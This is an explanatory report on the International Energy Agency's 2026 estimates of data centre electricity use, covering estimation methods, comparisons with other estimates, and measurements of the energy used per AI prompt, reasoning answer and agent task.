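# The International Energy Agency's 2026 findings on data centre electricity use and the bottlenecks to its growth

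## The agency, its report and the terms its figures use

Data centres are buildings full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. They store company records, serve websites and run cloud software, and a growing number train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments and grid planners have begun to watch the sector's electricity use closely, because a large data centre draws as much electricity as a city and a developer can often build one faster than a utility can build the power lines to supply it. On 16 April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres worldwide had used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Total world electricity demand grew by 3%.

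Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, put data centre electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh; one terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) and expect it to roughly double to 950 TWh by 2030. Use at AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of specialised AI chips, grew by 50% in 2025. Shortages of grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips tightened that year and are slowing construction. Developers have responded by seeking other sources of power, including gas plants beside their data centres and contracts with planned nuclear reactors.

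Data centres' 17% growth in demand was fast but started from a small base. The IEA's July press release, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), put world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. Growth of 3% therefore added roughly 830 TWh, of which data centres accounted for about 70 TWh, or one-twelfth. Factories, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main sources of growth, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), and demand from electric vehicles rose by 38%, more than twice as fast as demand from data centres.

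### The agency and its readers

Oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the 1973 oil embargo, and its work has since expanded from oil to all other fuels and electricity. It is based in Paris. When the report came out, the agency had 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, and 13 "association" countries, including China and India. Its staff, the Secretariat, collect energy statistics, build models and advise governments on energy policy. The 2026 report presents the Secretariat's views, which individual member governments may not share.

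The IEA's data centre figures are widely cited partly because few others exist. Spencer and colleagues write that data on the sector "remain patchy", and anyone who wants a world total has to assemble it from company reports, market research and modelling. The IEA already models the rest of the energy system, so it can compare data centres with air conditioning or steelmaking on the same basis. It also started its programme on energy and AI early, in 2024, according to its page *Artificial intelligence*. The agency has since worked on the subject with Canada and France during their presidencies of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, and with France and India on their AI summits.

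The figures then reach decision-makers. Kauf (2026), an IEA analyst, presented them at the Asia Clean Energy Forum in June 2026 in a slide deck, *Key questions on energy and AI*, and a full copy of the report is on file in a 2026 case before Quebec's energy regulator. Kauf rounds one figure in a slide heading, which gives the growth in data centre demand in 2025 as "almost 20%", while the chart beneath it shows 17%.

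The 17% figure that Bloomberg reported on 20 April came from the *Global Energy Review*. This is a different publication from the one released four days earlier, but the IEA produced both. Repeated appearances of the number can also look like corroboration, although they usually come from a single estimate.

### Three publications

The IEA's first report on the subject was *Energy and AI* (2025). The Star covered its release on 10 April 2025 in *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The report examined how much electricity AI and data centres need, how the energy sector could supply it, and what AI could do for the energy sector. It projected data centre electricity use under four scenarios. Use more than doubled by 2030 in the central scenario, which the agency calls the Base Case, and tripled in the highest.

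*Key Questions on Energy and AI* is the source of the finding that data centre electricity use surged in 2025. It builds on the agency's 2025 report and revises it where the agency has new data. The accompanying data file, listed under the same title, is dated 16 April 2026. Of the report's eleven questions, the first three concern demand, the next five concern supply and its effects on markets and prices, and the last three concern AI's influence on the energy sector and the wider economy.

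The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) updates *Electricity 2026*, the annual report on the whole power system that the agency published in February. Biller (2026), in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, gives the update's publication date as 23 July 2026. Most of the update concerns fuel prices, renewable generation and the effects of war in the Middle East on gas supplies, and data centres appear as one of several causes of rising demand. Its forecasts of 3.6% growth in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027 are for all electricity use, not for data centres alone.

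The agency has already slightly revised its central figure for 2030. In November 2026, its annual *World Energy Outlook* put data centre electricity use in 2030 at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

### Power and energy

These figures use units of both power and energy, which people often confuse. Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in watt-hours. Power relates to energy as a car's speed relates to the distance it covers. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large power plant, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts.

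To turn power into energy, multiply by time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws one gigawatt without pause for a year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 TWh.

Dividing a year's electricity use in TWh by 8.76 gives the average draw in GW. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW.

The IEA says a traditional data centre is usually 10 to 25 MW and a large AI one is more than 100 MW, which it equates with the consumption of 100,000 households. That is 1 kW per household on average. At that rate, the largest data centre under construction, which the agency compares to 2 million households, would draw about 2 GW.

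Announcements of new data centres nearly always give a capacity in megawatts or gigawatts, and multiplying it by the 8,760 hours in a year overstates how much electricity the site will use. Developers fill a building with servers gradually, and they often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. Installed servers also do not all work at full power all the time, which engineers express as a load factor, the average draw divided by the peak draw. Two data centres announced at "100 megawatts" can be quite different buildings, because developers may be announcing different kinds of capacity. Spencer and colleagues distinguish the rated power of the computing equipment alone, the total that includes cooling and other auxiliary equipment, and the maximum the building could hold if completely full.

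### The terms for sites, chips and workloads

An ordinary server runs on central processing units, general-purpose chips that handle most everyday computing. AI models need enormous numbers of simple calculations done in parallel, so operators use chips called accelerators. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that the American company Nvidia dominates. Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI-focused data centre is one with large numbers of servers built around accelerators.

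The 50% growth figure therefore describes a class of buildings. It is a reasonable guide to the growth of AI's electricity use but not an exact measure, because AI models also run in general-purpose data centres.

Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it takes thousands of accelerators running together for weeks or months. Inference is the use of a trained model by people and programs, for example to answer a question, write code or make a video. The electricity used for training depends on how many models companies build and how large they are, while the electricity used for inference depends on how many people use the models and what they ask for.

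Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. Colocation companies rent out space where customers install their own machines. Many businesses and public institutions still run data centres for their own use, and these are usually smaller and less efficient.

The common measure of a site's efficiency is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

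PUE = electricity used by the whole site ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment.

A power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 means that for every kilowatt-hour going to the servers, storage and network equipment, another 0.3 goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. The lowest possible value is 1. PUE measures only overhead, so an operator who installs chips that do twice the work per watt may see no improvement in it.

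These terms can be used to convert a capacity figure into a consumption figure. For example, a hypothetical site might have computing equipment with a rated power of 100 MW, an average draw of 60 MW over the year, and a PUE of 1.3. The site would then take an average of 78 MW from the grid and use 0.68 TWh over the year's 8,760 hours. Multiplying the rated power by the same number of hours would give 0.88 TWh.

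### How electricity reaches a server

A developer first needs a grid connection, which is both a physical link to the network and a contract. Before agreeing to one, the grid operator studies whether its existing lines can carry the new load or it must build more. Power arrives at a substation at high voltage, and transformers step it down. Switchgear, the industrial equivalent of a household fuse box, divides the power among the building's circuits. Some goes to chillers, pumps and fans, and the rest goes to the racks, which are roughly refrigerator-sized cabinets that hold the servers. Along the way to the racks, rectifiers turn the grid's alternating current into the direct current that chips use.

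Operators cannot let the servers lose power even for a second, so they place an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, between the grid and the racks. If the grid fails, the batteries take over at once and carry the load for some minutes while backup generators, most of which burn diesel, start up. A few developers now also plan to generate their main supply onsite.

Every link in this chain is either equipment that someone has to manufacture or a permission that someone has to grant. A late transformer or a refused grid connection can leave a finished building without power.

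### Who made the report, and from what

Laura Cozzi, the IEA's director for sustainability, technology and outlooks, directed the 2026 report. Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh coordinated it and led the writing, and 15 other lead authors worked on particular parts of the analysis. The projections come from the agency's own models of data centre demand. The authors also used the hyperscalers' published reports and commercial data, including records of planned data centres from the research firm Omdia and financial data from S&P Global. Other members of the team used satellite images to track the construction of AI data centres and the gas plants that some developers are building next to them. The agency surveyed energy companies about their use of AI, and economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) contributed work on productivity.

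Unlike a press announcement, a satellite image shows whether a builder has cleared the land or put up the turbines, but it doesn't show how much electricity the site uses. Omdia's list covers projects that developers intend to build, including some they never will.

The acknowledgements name thirty outside reviewers. They include one each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the oil company Chevron, power equipment makers such as GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Schneider Electric, and PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest electricity market in the United States. Fourteen of the thirty work for technology companies, equipment makers or energy producers. The others include civil servants, think-tank analysts and researchers with long records in this field, such as Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s. Sasha Luccioni, who is known for measuring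 the energy use of AI models, is independent of the hyperscalers but not of the AI industry, and is listed under Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

A group like this can catch mistakes that the IEA's staff would miss. GE Vernova knows how many turbines customers have ordered, PJM knows which data centres have asked to connect, and Amazon knows what its own sites consume. Koomey and Luccioni can object if a company's account of its efficiency looks too flattering.

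The companies with this knowledge also have commercial interests. Hyperscalers want permits and grid connections quickly, and do not want the public to blame them for higher electricity bills. Turbine makers and Nvidia gain when investors and governments expect demand to keep climbing. These interests do not all push the estimates in one direction, which limits the risk of a uniform bias, but nearly all of these companies want more data centres. Many governments do too, and Spencer and colleagues describe a growing number of countries with policies to support the sector.

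The agency also wants the industry's cooperation. The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, announced a new platform for governments and industry to discuss energy and AI regularly in the agency's April 2026 press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA also invited executives from technology and energy companies to join people from government on a panel at the report's presentation. Because the IEA depends on companies for data and attendance, it has some reason to avoid offending them.

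Nothing in the published record shows that a reviewer distorted a figure, and the hyperscalers might have preferred to do without some of the recommendations. Spencer and colleagues call for technology companies to disclose more about their energy use, and they point to tariffs as a way for governments to share the cost of new power plants and grid upgrades fairly. Outsiders can check only part of the work. The data file gives installed capacity, PUE, load factor and consumption for the world and by region. But Omdia sells its project records commercially, and the acknowledgements list only the reviewers' names and employers, not the changes each one requested.

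## How the 2025 electricity figures were estimated

The estimate that data centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025 comes from a model, because no meter covers all the world's data centres. Utilities bill individual sites, a company's own server room often shares a meter with the offices around it, and few operators publish how much electricity they use. Spencer and colleagues calculate that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 (416 in their data tables) and 485 TWh in 2025. Measured from 416 TWh, the increase is 16.6%, or 69 TWh, which the IEA rounds to 70. Use grew by 16% in 2024, from 360 TWh in 2023.

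The agency says its 2025 estimate is in line with its projections. This is a weak test, because largely the same model produced both.

### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, developed the method over the past two decades. It starts from sales of computer equipment, which market research firms track much more closely than anyone tracks electricity use. The IEA's version has five steps:

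1. Analysts count the servers that manufacturers ship each year. The main figures come from the market research firm IDC, and the IEA compares them with data from Omdia and others.
2. They subtract machines that have reached the end of their working lives, which leaves the stock in use.
3. They estimate the average power each type of server draws over a year.
4. They add storage drives and the network equipment inside the buildings. Phone masts and the cables that carry data to users fall outside the count.
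5. They multiply the result by the PUE typical of each kind of site in each region, to include cooling and other overheads.

For a server, the IEA calculates average power as

(maximum draw − idle draw) × utilisation + idle draw,

where utilisation is the share of the server's computing capacity in use. The idle draw appears twice because a server with no work to do still uses electricity. The maximum draw is the most a server takes in operation. It differs from the rated power in the manufacturer's specification, especially for AI servers.

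The IEA bases many of its inputs on US data. It takes server lifetimes, power draw and utilisation from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on the United States and applies them worldwide. In the laboratory's 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years on average and conventional servers 5.7 years. They set the idle draw of an AI server at 20% of its rated power. By 2030, they expect utilisation to be 80% for servers that train models and 20% for servers that run them.

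### An example with one gigawatt of servers

Suppose manufacturers ship AI servers with a combined rated power of 1 GW. Assume that their maximum draw in practice is 0.8 GW, that they draw 0.2 GW when idle, and that half of them train models while the other half run them, so that average utilisation is 50%. Their average draw is then

(0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5 GW.

The servers use 4.4 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. At a PUE of 1.2, the whole site uses 5.3 TWh. Multiplying the rated power by the hours in a year and then adding cooling would give 10.5 TWh, twice as much.

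Even 5.3 TWh overstates how much the shipment adds to demand in its first year. If the servers arrive evenly over twelve months, they run for six months on average and use about 2.6 TWh before the year ends. The other half of the increase comes the next year, so part of the growth in 2025 came from servers bought in 2024. Some new servers also replace old ones. If the operator switches off older machines that drew 0.1 GW on average, the net increase over a full year falls to 4.2 TWh. Shipment data also don't show whether the servers have been plugged in, which matters more when grid connections are scarce.

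The estimate depends heavily on the servers' assumed idle power and utilisation. If idle servers draw 30% of their rated power, and servers running finished models have a utilisation of 30% instead of 20%, the same gigawatt of capacity draws 0.575 GW, or 15% more. When Smith and colleagues made these two changes in their model of the United States, their total for 2030 rose by a fifth.

The IEA's world totals show a similar gap between capacity and use. Computing equipment in data centres had a rated capacity of 82 GW in 2025. At full power all year, it would have used 718 TWh. The IEA estimates that it used 352 TWh, 49% of that maximum, and that cooling and other overheads used the remaining 133 TWh of the 485 TWh total.

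Computing capacity grew by 21% in 2025, but total electricity use grew by only 17%, mainly because average PUE fell from 1.41 to 1.38, which saved about 11 TWh. Part of the saving came from a shift towards hyperscale sites, with a PUE of 1.13, and away from companies' own data centres, with a PUE of 1.89. The rest came from improvements within each type of site, for which the IEA relies on efficiency data reported by Google. If smaller operators improved more slowly than Google, the true total would be a few TWh higher.

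### Uncertainty in the shipment data

According to Smith and colleagues, market research firms estimate how many chips are shipped by combining reports from server makers with data on chip foundries and memory production. They often estimate revenue first, then divide it by an average selling price to get the number of units. Chips that Google, Amazon and Meta design for themselves are the hardest to count, because the manufacturers usually report revenue from custom chips as a single sum and the three companies rarely say how many they have installed.

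These counts can change later. Smith and colleagues now put US use in 2024 at 192 TWh, at the low end of the range their laboratory published in December 2024. Analysts have lowered their counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, and the laboratory has revised its assumptions about servers that run trained models.

The 2025 figure is more likely to be revised in this way than the figures for earlier years. The IEA cites an IDC shipment series from 2024, so its 2025 value was a forecast, although the agency checked it against newer data. Smith and colleagues had shipment data for only the first three quarters of 2025, and they treat 2024 as their last historical year and 2025 as partly a projection.

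Some errors affect the estimated level of consumption but not its growth rate. If the IEA's PUE values were 5% too low in both years, actual use would have been about 437 TWh in 2024 and 509 TWh in 2025, and growth would still be 17%. An error in the number of new AI servers would change the growth rate, because those servers account for most of the increase between the two years.

### What the companies reported

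The IEA has one source of evidence that doesn't depend on shipments. Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, or 26% of the agency's world total for that year, and their combined use had grown by 20%. These figures come from the companies' own reports, except for Amazon's, which Spencer and colleagues inferred from data on water use. Such an estimate requires a figure for a site's water use per kilowatt-hour, and any error in that figure carries over to the result.

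The companies' figures support the finding of rapid growth but can't confirm the 17%, because none of the four had reported its 2025 electricity use when the IEA wrote its report. Their figures also differ from the model's figures for hyperscale data centres. In the IEA's tables, these centres used 166 TWh in 2024, 50% more than the four companies, and their use grew by 12% that year, compared with 20% for the companies. Other companies also run hyperscale sites, which would explain some of the difference in total use. The difference in growth may arise partly because large technology companies also rent space in colocation sites, where the model shows electricity use rising by 29% in 2024. The IEA doesn't publish a reconciliation of the two sets of figures.

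### The 50% rise at AI-focused sites

The data tables in the IEA's report divide consumption by region and type of operator, but they don't separate AI-focused data centres. The website Our World in Data uses IEA data to show that AI-focused sites consumed 155 TWh in 2025 and all other data centres consumed 330 TWh. If use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%, it was about 103 TWh in 2024, so these sites added roughly 52 TWh, or three-quarters of the total increase of 69 TWh.

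All other data centres added about 17 TWh, growing by between 5% and 6%. Without the AI-focused sites, the sector would have grown faster than world electricity demand, but not by much. The exact shares depend on rounding. If the unrounded growth rate of AI-focused sites were between 45% and 55%, they would have added between 48 and 55 TWh.

The headline growth figure depends on the IEA's estimates for AI-focused sites, which are the least certain part of its model. If those estimates were 10% too high in both years, total growth in 2025 would be a little under 16%.

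Electricity use at these sites grew much more slowly than AI use. The IEA notes that the major AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. A fall in energy use per task partly offset that growth.

### Share of world and US demand

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, the summary of its July 2026 Mid-Year Update, puts world demand in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. Data centres' 485 TWh was about 1.7% of that. The April report gives the share as slightly more than 1.5%, which implies a larger world total. That total may be all the electricity generated, including what power plants used themselves and what the grid lost on the way to customers.

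Data centres accounted for a larger share of the growth in demand, about 8% of the 830 TWh increase. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, the electricity chapter of its 2026 *Global Energy Review*, rounds the world increase to 800 TWh, which would make the share nearly 9%. China accounted for 58% of the increase in world demand.

According to the same chapter, data centres accounted for around half of the 2% growth in total US electricity demand. A cold winter also raised demand for heating.

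Other figures support the estimate that data centres accounted for half of the growth in US electricity use. The IEA's data tables show US data centres using 183 TWh in 2024 and 224 TWh in 2025, an increase of 41 TWh and about three-fifths of the growth in data centre use worldwide. Smith and colleagues calculate that their figure of 192 TWh for US data centres in 2024 was 4.7% of US electricity use, which implies a national total of about 4,100 TWh. Growth of 2% on that total is about 82 TWh, twice the increase from data centres. This confirms the arithmetic but not the 41 TWh itself, which comes from the shipment model.

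### How other estimates compare

Gartner (2026), a market research company, put world data centre consumption at 447 TWh in 2025, 8% below the IEA's figure. It estimated growth of 15.5%, which implies about 387 TWh in 2024. Gartner counts the electricity used by AI servers separately from cooling. It estimates that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025, up 84%, and that conventional servers used 193 TWh, up less than 1%. AI servers, excluding their cooling, thus accounted for about 43 TWh of the total increase of 60 TWh.

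Gartner's 95 TWh is lower than the IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused sites partly because the IEA's figure also includes cooling, storage and network equipment, and any conventional servers in the same buildings. Multiplying Gartner's figure by the IEA's average PUE of 1.38 to account for overheads raises it to 131 TWh.

The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, made a third estimate of world use. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports that the think tank found the same growth rate as the IEA but a higher level of use, nearly 2% of world electricity. That would be up to about 570 TWh, based on the Mid-Year Update's figure for world demand. The think tank's estimate is higher than the IEA's for the United States (256 TWh compared with 224 TWh) and lower for China (74 TWh compared with 117 TWh), but their combined totals for the two countries differ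 by 11 TWh.

The IEA's regional figures are less certain than its world total. It divides the world's servers among countries using IDC's regional sales data, an index of how digital each economy is, market revenues and lists of projects. An error in this division would shift estimated consumption from one country to another without changing the total.

For the United States in 2024, the estimates are much closer together. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues at EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, gives a range of 177 to 192 TWh. Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh. EPRI's estimate is based on records of data centres in each state, including those under construction, rather than on chip sales. It includes cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues leave out, so removing the mining would lower EPRI's range and widen the gap between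 the two estimates. Smith and colleagues' figure may be slightly too high because they have no data on how many custom AI chips go to other countries and assume that all of them go to the United States.

| Estimate | Area | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spencer and colleagues | World | 416 | 485 | Server shipments |
| Gartner | World | about 387 | 447 | Not described in its release |
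| International Data Center Authority, in Storrow | World | – | up to about 570 | Not described in the article |
| Spencer and colleagues | US | 183 | 224 | Server shipments |
| Smith and colleagues | US | 192 | – | Server shipments |
| Blanford and colleagues | US | 177–192 | – | Records of sites, including cryptocurrency mining |
| International Data Center Authority, in Storrow | US | – | 256 | Not described in the article |

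*AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton's review of the research, concludes that historical estimates "now broadly line up", which they did not in earlier years. They do for the United States in 2024, where the IEA's figure is within 5% of the laboratory's. But the two figures are not independent, because the IEA borrowed the laboratory's method and many of its assumptions, and both bought data from IDC and Omdia. EPRI's estimate is better corroboration because it starts from the buildings. For the world in 2025, the highest and lowest estimates differ by more than 120 TWh, which is more than any estimate of a year's growth.

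Figures in gigawatts can seem to disagree far more. Quartz (2026) cites a forecast by 451 Research, part of S&P Global, that US data centres' demand for grid power would rise by 22% in 2025 to 61.8 GW. A constant draw of 61.8 GW would use 541 TWh in a year, more than the IEA's figure for the entire world. The IEA's 224 TWh for the United States is an average draw of about 26 GW. Most of the gap disappears if the 61.8 GW is the capacity that sites need at their peak, including a margin for breakdowns. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use only about half of their grid connection capacity on average. The IEA's growth rate for US data centres is also 22%.

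Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, calculates that running all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would take about 30 GW of capacity. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for the rest of the server, the network and cooling. The IEA's 155 TWh at AI-focused sites equals average use of about 18 GW, or 60% of that capacity. This is plausible because the machines don't always run at full power and many arrived partway through the year.

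The estimates diverge more for 2026. Gartner expects growth to speed up to 26% and consumption to reach 565 TWh, an increase of 118 TWh. The IEA's April report gives no figure for 2026, but steady growth from 485 TWh to its central projection for 2030 would add about 70 TWh in 2026. The Mid-Year Update forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026, or about 1,030 TWh. Data centres would account for 7% of that increase on the IEA's path and 11% on Gartner's.

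## Measurements of the energy used per AI task

Server shipments can indicate how much electricity data centres use, but not what the servers use it for. Researchers and a few companies have instead measured or modelled the energy used by a single task, such as answering a question. The IEA says energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Total use still rises because people run many more tasks and newer kinds of task need far more energy than a short answer.

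Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If every task had needed a tenth of the energy it did before, these data centres would have done roughly 15 times as much work (1.5 ÷ 0.1). The major providers' user numbers only tripled, so the rest of the increase would have to come from more tasks per user, heavier tasks, training, or software that calls AI models without a user's request.

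### Chat prompts

Google has published the best-documented figure. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power draw of the machines that serve the company's Gemini assistant, added cooling and other overheads, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, and idle standby machines and site overheads for 0.02 each. Counting only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gave 0.10 Wh.

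Google calculated its median of 0.24 Wh per prompt in an unusual way. It worked out the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. Long and demanding prompts hardly affect the result, although they use a disproportionate share of the electricity, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would understate the total. The figure also excludes training and users' own devices. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) adds that it doesn't cover requests for images or video.

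By the same measure, energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. But the median can drop sharply when a smaller model starts handling the median prompt, even if no individual model has improved. The 33-fold fall is also one company's result for one product, so it is weak evidence for a general decline of tenfold a year.

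Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He didn't explain how OpenAI arrived at the number or which equipment it covers.

Microsoft's researchers built an estimate from public data instead. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, calculate roughly

energy per query = PUE × server power × (tokens in the answer ÷ tokens the server generates per second).

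A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. For example, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips that draws 7.1 kW and generates 2,300 tokens a second across all its users spends the equivalent of 0.13 seconds on a 300-token answer. That takes 0.26 Wh, or 0.31 Wh at a PUE of 1.2. The median in the study's simulations was also 0.31 Wh, and half of the simulated queries fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The IEA quotes 0.34 Wh from an earlier version of the study. The estimate assumes busy, well-run servers, and it uses large models that anyone can download as stand-ins for commercial ones, whose size is usually secret.

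These figures agree fairly well. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, includes five for mainstream chat services that lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Only Google's is a measurement; three of the others come from models, and the last is Altman's statement.

### Tests on open-weight models

Outsiders can measure open-weight models directly, because developers publish the files needed to run them. The AI Energy Score project, led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, gives each model 1,000 prompts on the same type of Nvidia chip and records the energy the chips use. This makes the models comparable. However, the tests run one prompt at a time, while a commercial service handles many together. Oviedo and colleagues convert the project's result for one Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to about 1 Wh per query, 11 times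 their own estimate of 0.09 Wh. They conclude that tests and estimates of this kind overstate energy use in large services by a factor of 4 to 20.

The project's December 2025 round covered 40 models. According to Fortune (2025), models used 30 times as much energy on average with reasoning as without it. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. A slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1 model used 50 Wh per 1,000 prompts without reasoning and 7,626 Wh with it, about 150 times as much.

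Tests from 2026 in which many requests were served at once show a smaller increase in energy use from reasoning. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models on mathematics, science, coding and other problems. Switching reasoning on raised the energy used by the chips 3.7-fold on average. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that extended reasoning produced only 21% to 75% more tokens per problem, at almost the same energy per token.

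Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much the models write without reasoning. Reasoning can multiply the length of a one-sentence answer to a simple prompt far more than that of a long solution to a mathematics problem. Yang and Armour also capped the length of answers, and raising the cap increased energy use by up to 6.1 times. None of these ratios therefore applies to reasoning in general.

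### Where the savings come from

Smaller models save energy because each token takes less computation. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Oviedo and colleagues credit this technique with cutting energy use by a factor of 5 to 10. Other developers build "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A small model can still use a lot of energy if it writes very long answers. Yang and Armour found that one model with reasoning switched on used 27 times as much energy as a similar-sized model without reasoning, and scored slightly lower.

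Batching means processing many users' requests together. A chip fetches the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and batching lets many requests share each fetch. *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that raising the load from 1 to 16 requests a second made the system 3.2 times as energy-efficient. The gain shrinks for long answers, which leave less room in the chip's memory for other requests.

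Lower-precision arithmetic uses fewer bits per number, so the chip moves less data. Yang and Armour found that going from 16 bits to 8 cut energy by about a quarter with no measurable loss in test scores. Oviedo and colleagues assume the same change makes a server 1.7 times as fast, which would cut energy by about 40% if its power draw stayed the same.

The IEA says the leading AI chips have improved by roughly 30% to 40% a year in calculations per watt, although progress is slowing. Over five years, that rate compounds to a 3.7- to 5.4-fold gain. The agency also cites research showing that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Together, the two trends give about a fourfold improvement a year. To reach tenfold a year, the rest would have to come from batching, other serving software and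 moving users to smaller models, and these savings are harder to repeat every year.

There is a firm limit to how much energy a site can save on cooling and power equipment. For every 100 kWh used by its computing equipment, a site with a PUE of 1.6 uses 160 kWh in total and one with a PUE of 1.2 uses 120 kWh. Overheads fall by two-thirds, from 60 to 20 kWh, but total use falls by only a quarter. Cutting the PUE from 1.2 to 1, the lowest possible value, would save another 17%. Builders largely determine a site's PUE when they choose its location and cooling system, so older sites will improve slowly.

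Oviedo and colleagues estimate that improvements already in use or close to it could together cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. The lower figure comes from multiplying a factor of 1.5 from hardware, 2 from serving software and about 2.5 from models.

### Reasoning, agents and video

In the same study, a long reasoning answer of about 5,000 tokens uses an estimated 3.9 Wh, 13 times as much as an ordinary query. If a tenth of all queries were this long, the electricity needed to serve a billion queries a day would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The study probably underestimates the energy used by very long answers, because its calculation doesn't include servers slowing down as an answer grows.

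Its estimate is well below some others. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites a modelled figure of 33.8 Wh for a demanding prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5, with 10,000 tokens of input and only 1,500 of output. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) added reasoning tasks to tests that imitate commercial serving. It measured a median of 7.45 Wh for the full DeepSeek-R1 model on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens, according to Oviedo and colleagues. That figure covers the chips alone, but it is better evidence than either modelled estimate because it was measured.

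Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, calling the model again after each one and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The IEA estimates that an agent's task takes 1.14 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with it, counting only the energy used by the chips. Our World in Data reads the agency's chart the same way. The IEA scaled up the AI Energy Score results for the slimmed-down DeepSeek model, 0.05 Wh without reasoning and 7.6 Wh with it, to a task of four to six calls. The 50 Wh figure is therefore calculated, not measured, and may be too high or too low. The underlying tests ran without batching, which overstates the energy used per call, but real agents often make more than six calls, which raises the energy used per task.

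Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who works at the payments company Stripe, examined eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Skeptical Science republished the analysis in August 2026 as *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Hausfather's 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and processed 3.2 billion tokens. They used an estimated 170 kWh of electricity, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

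The token counts come from the software's logs, but Hausfather had to assume the energy per token. About 96% of the tokens were text that the agent had already processed and was rereading from memory, and no provider publishes the energy this takes. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) derived factors of 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million reread tokens. Applying these factors to Hausfather's token counts gives about 190 kWh, of which rereading accounts for roughly 120 kWh, so the total depends heavily on the factor assumed for rereading.

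Couch estimated 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session of 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh for around ten million tokens. The estimates are close per million tokens, at 69 and 60 Wh, so nearly all of the difference comes from how much work each person gave the agent. Both are heavy users, so their sessions are a poor guide to a typical one.

An agent also uses hardware differently from a chatbot. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, an agent handling one request at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server, partly because the chips sat idle while the agent used its tools. Commercial providers can process other customers' requests during that time, so the difference should be much smaller for them.

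The amount people can read limits the demand for chat. Kauf notes that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Agents are less constrained by this limit because they can work unattended, and much of what they generate goes to other software or back into the model. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) therefore argues for measuring the energy used per completed goal, since energy per call can fall while energy for the whole task rises.

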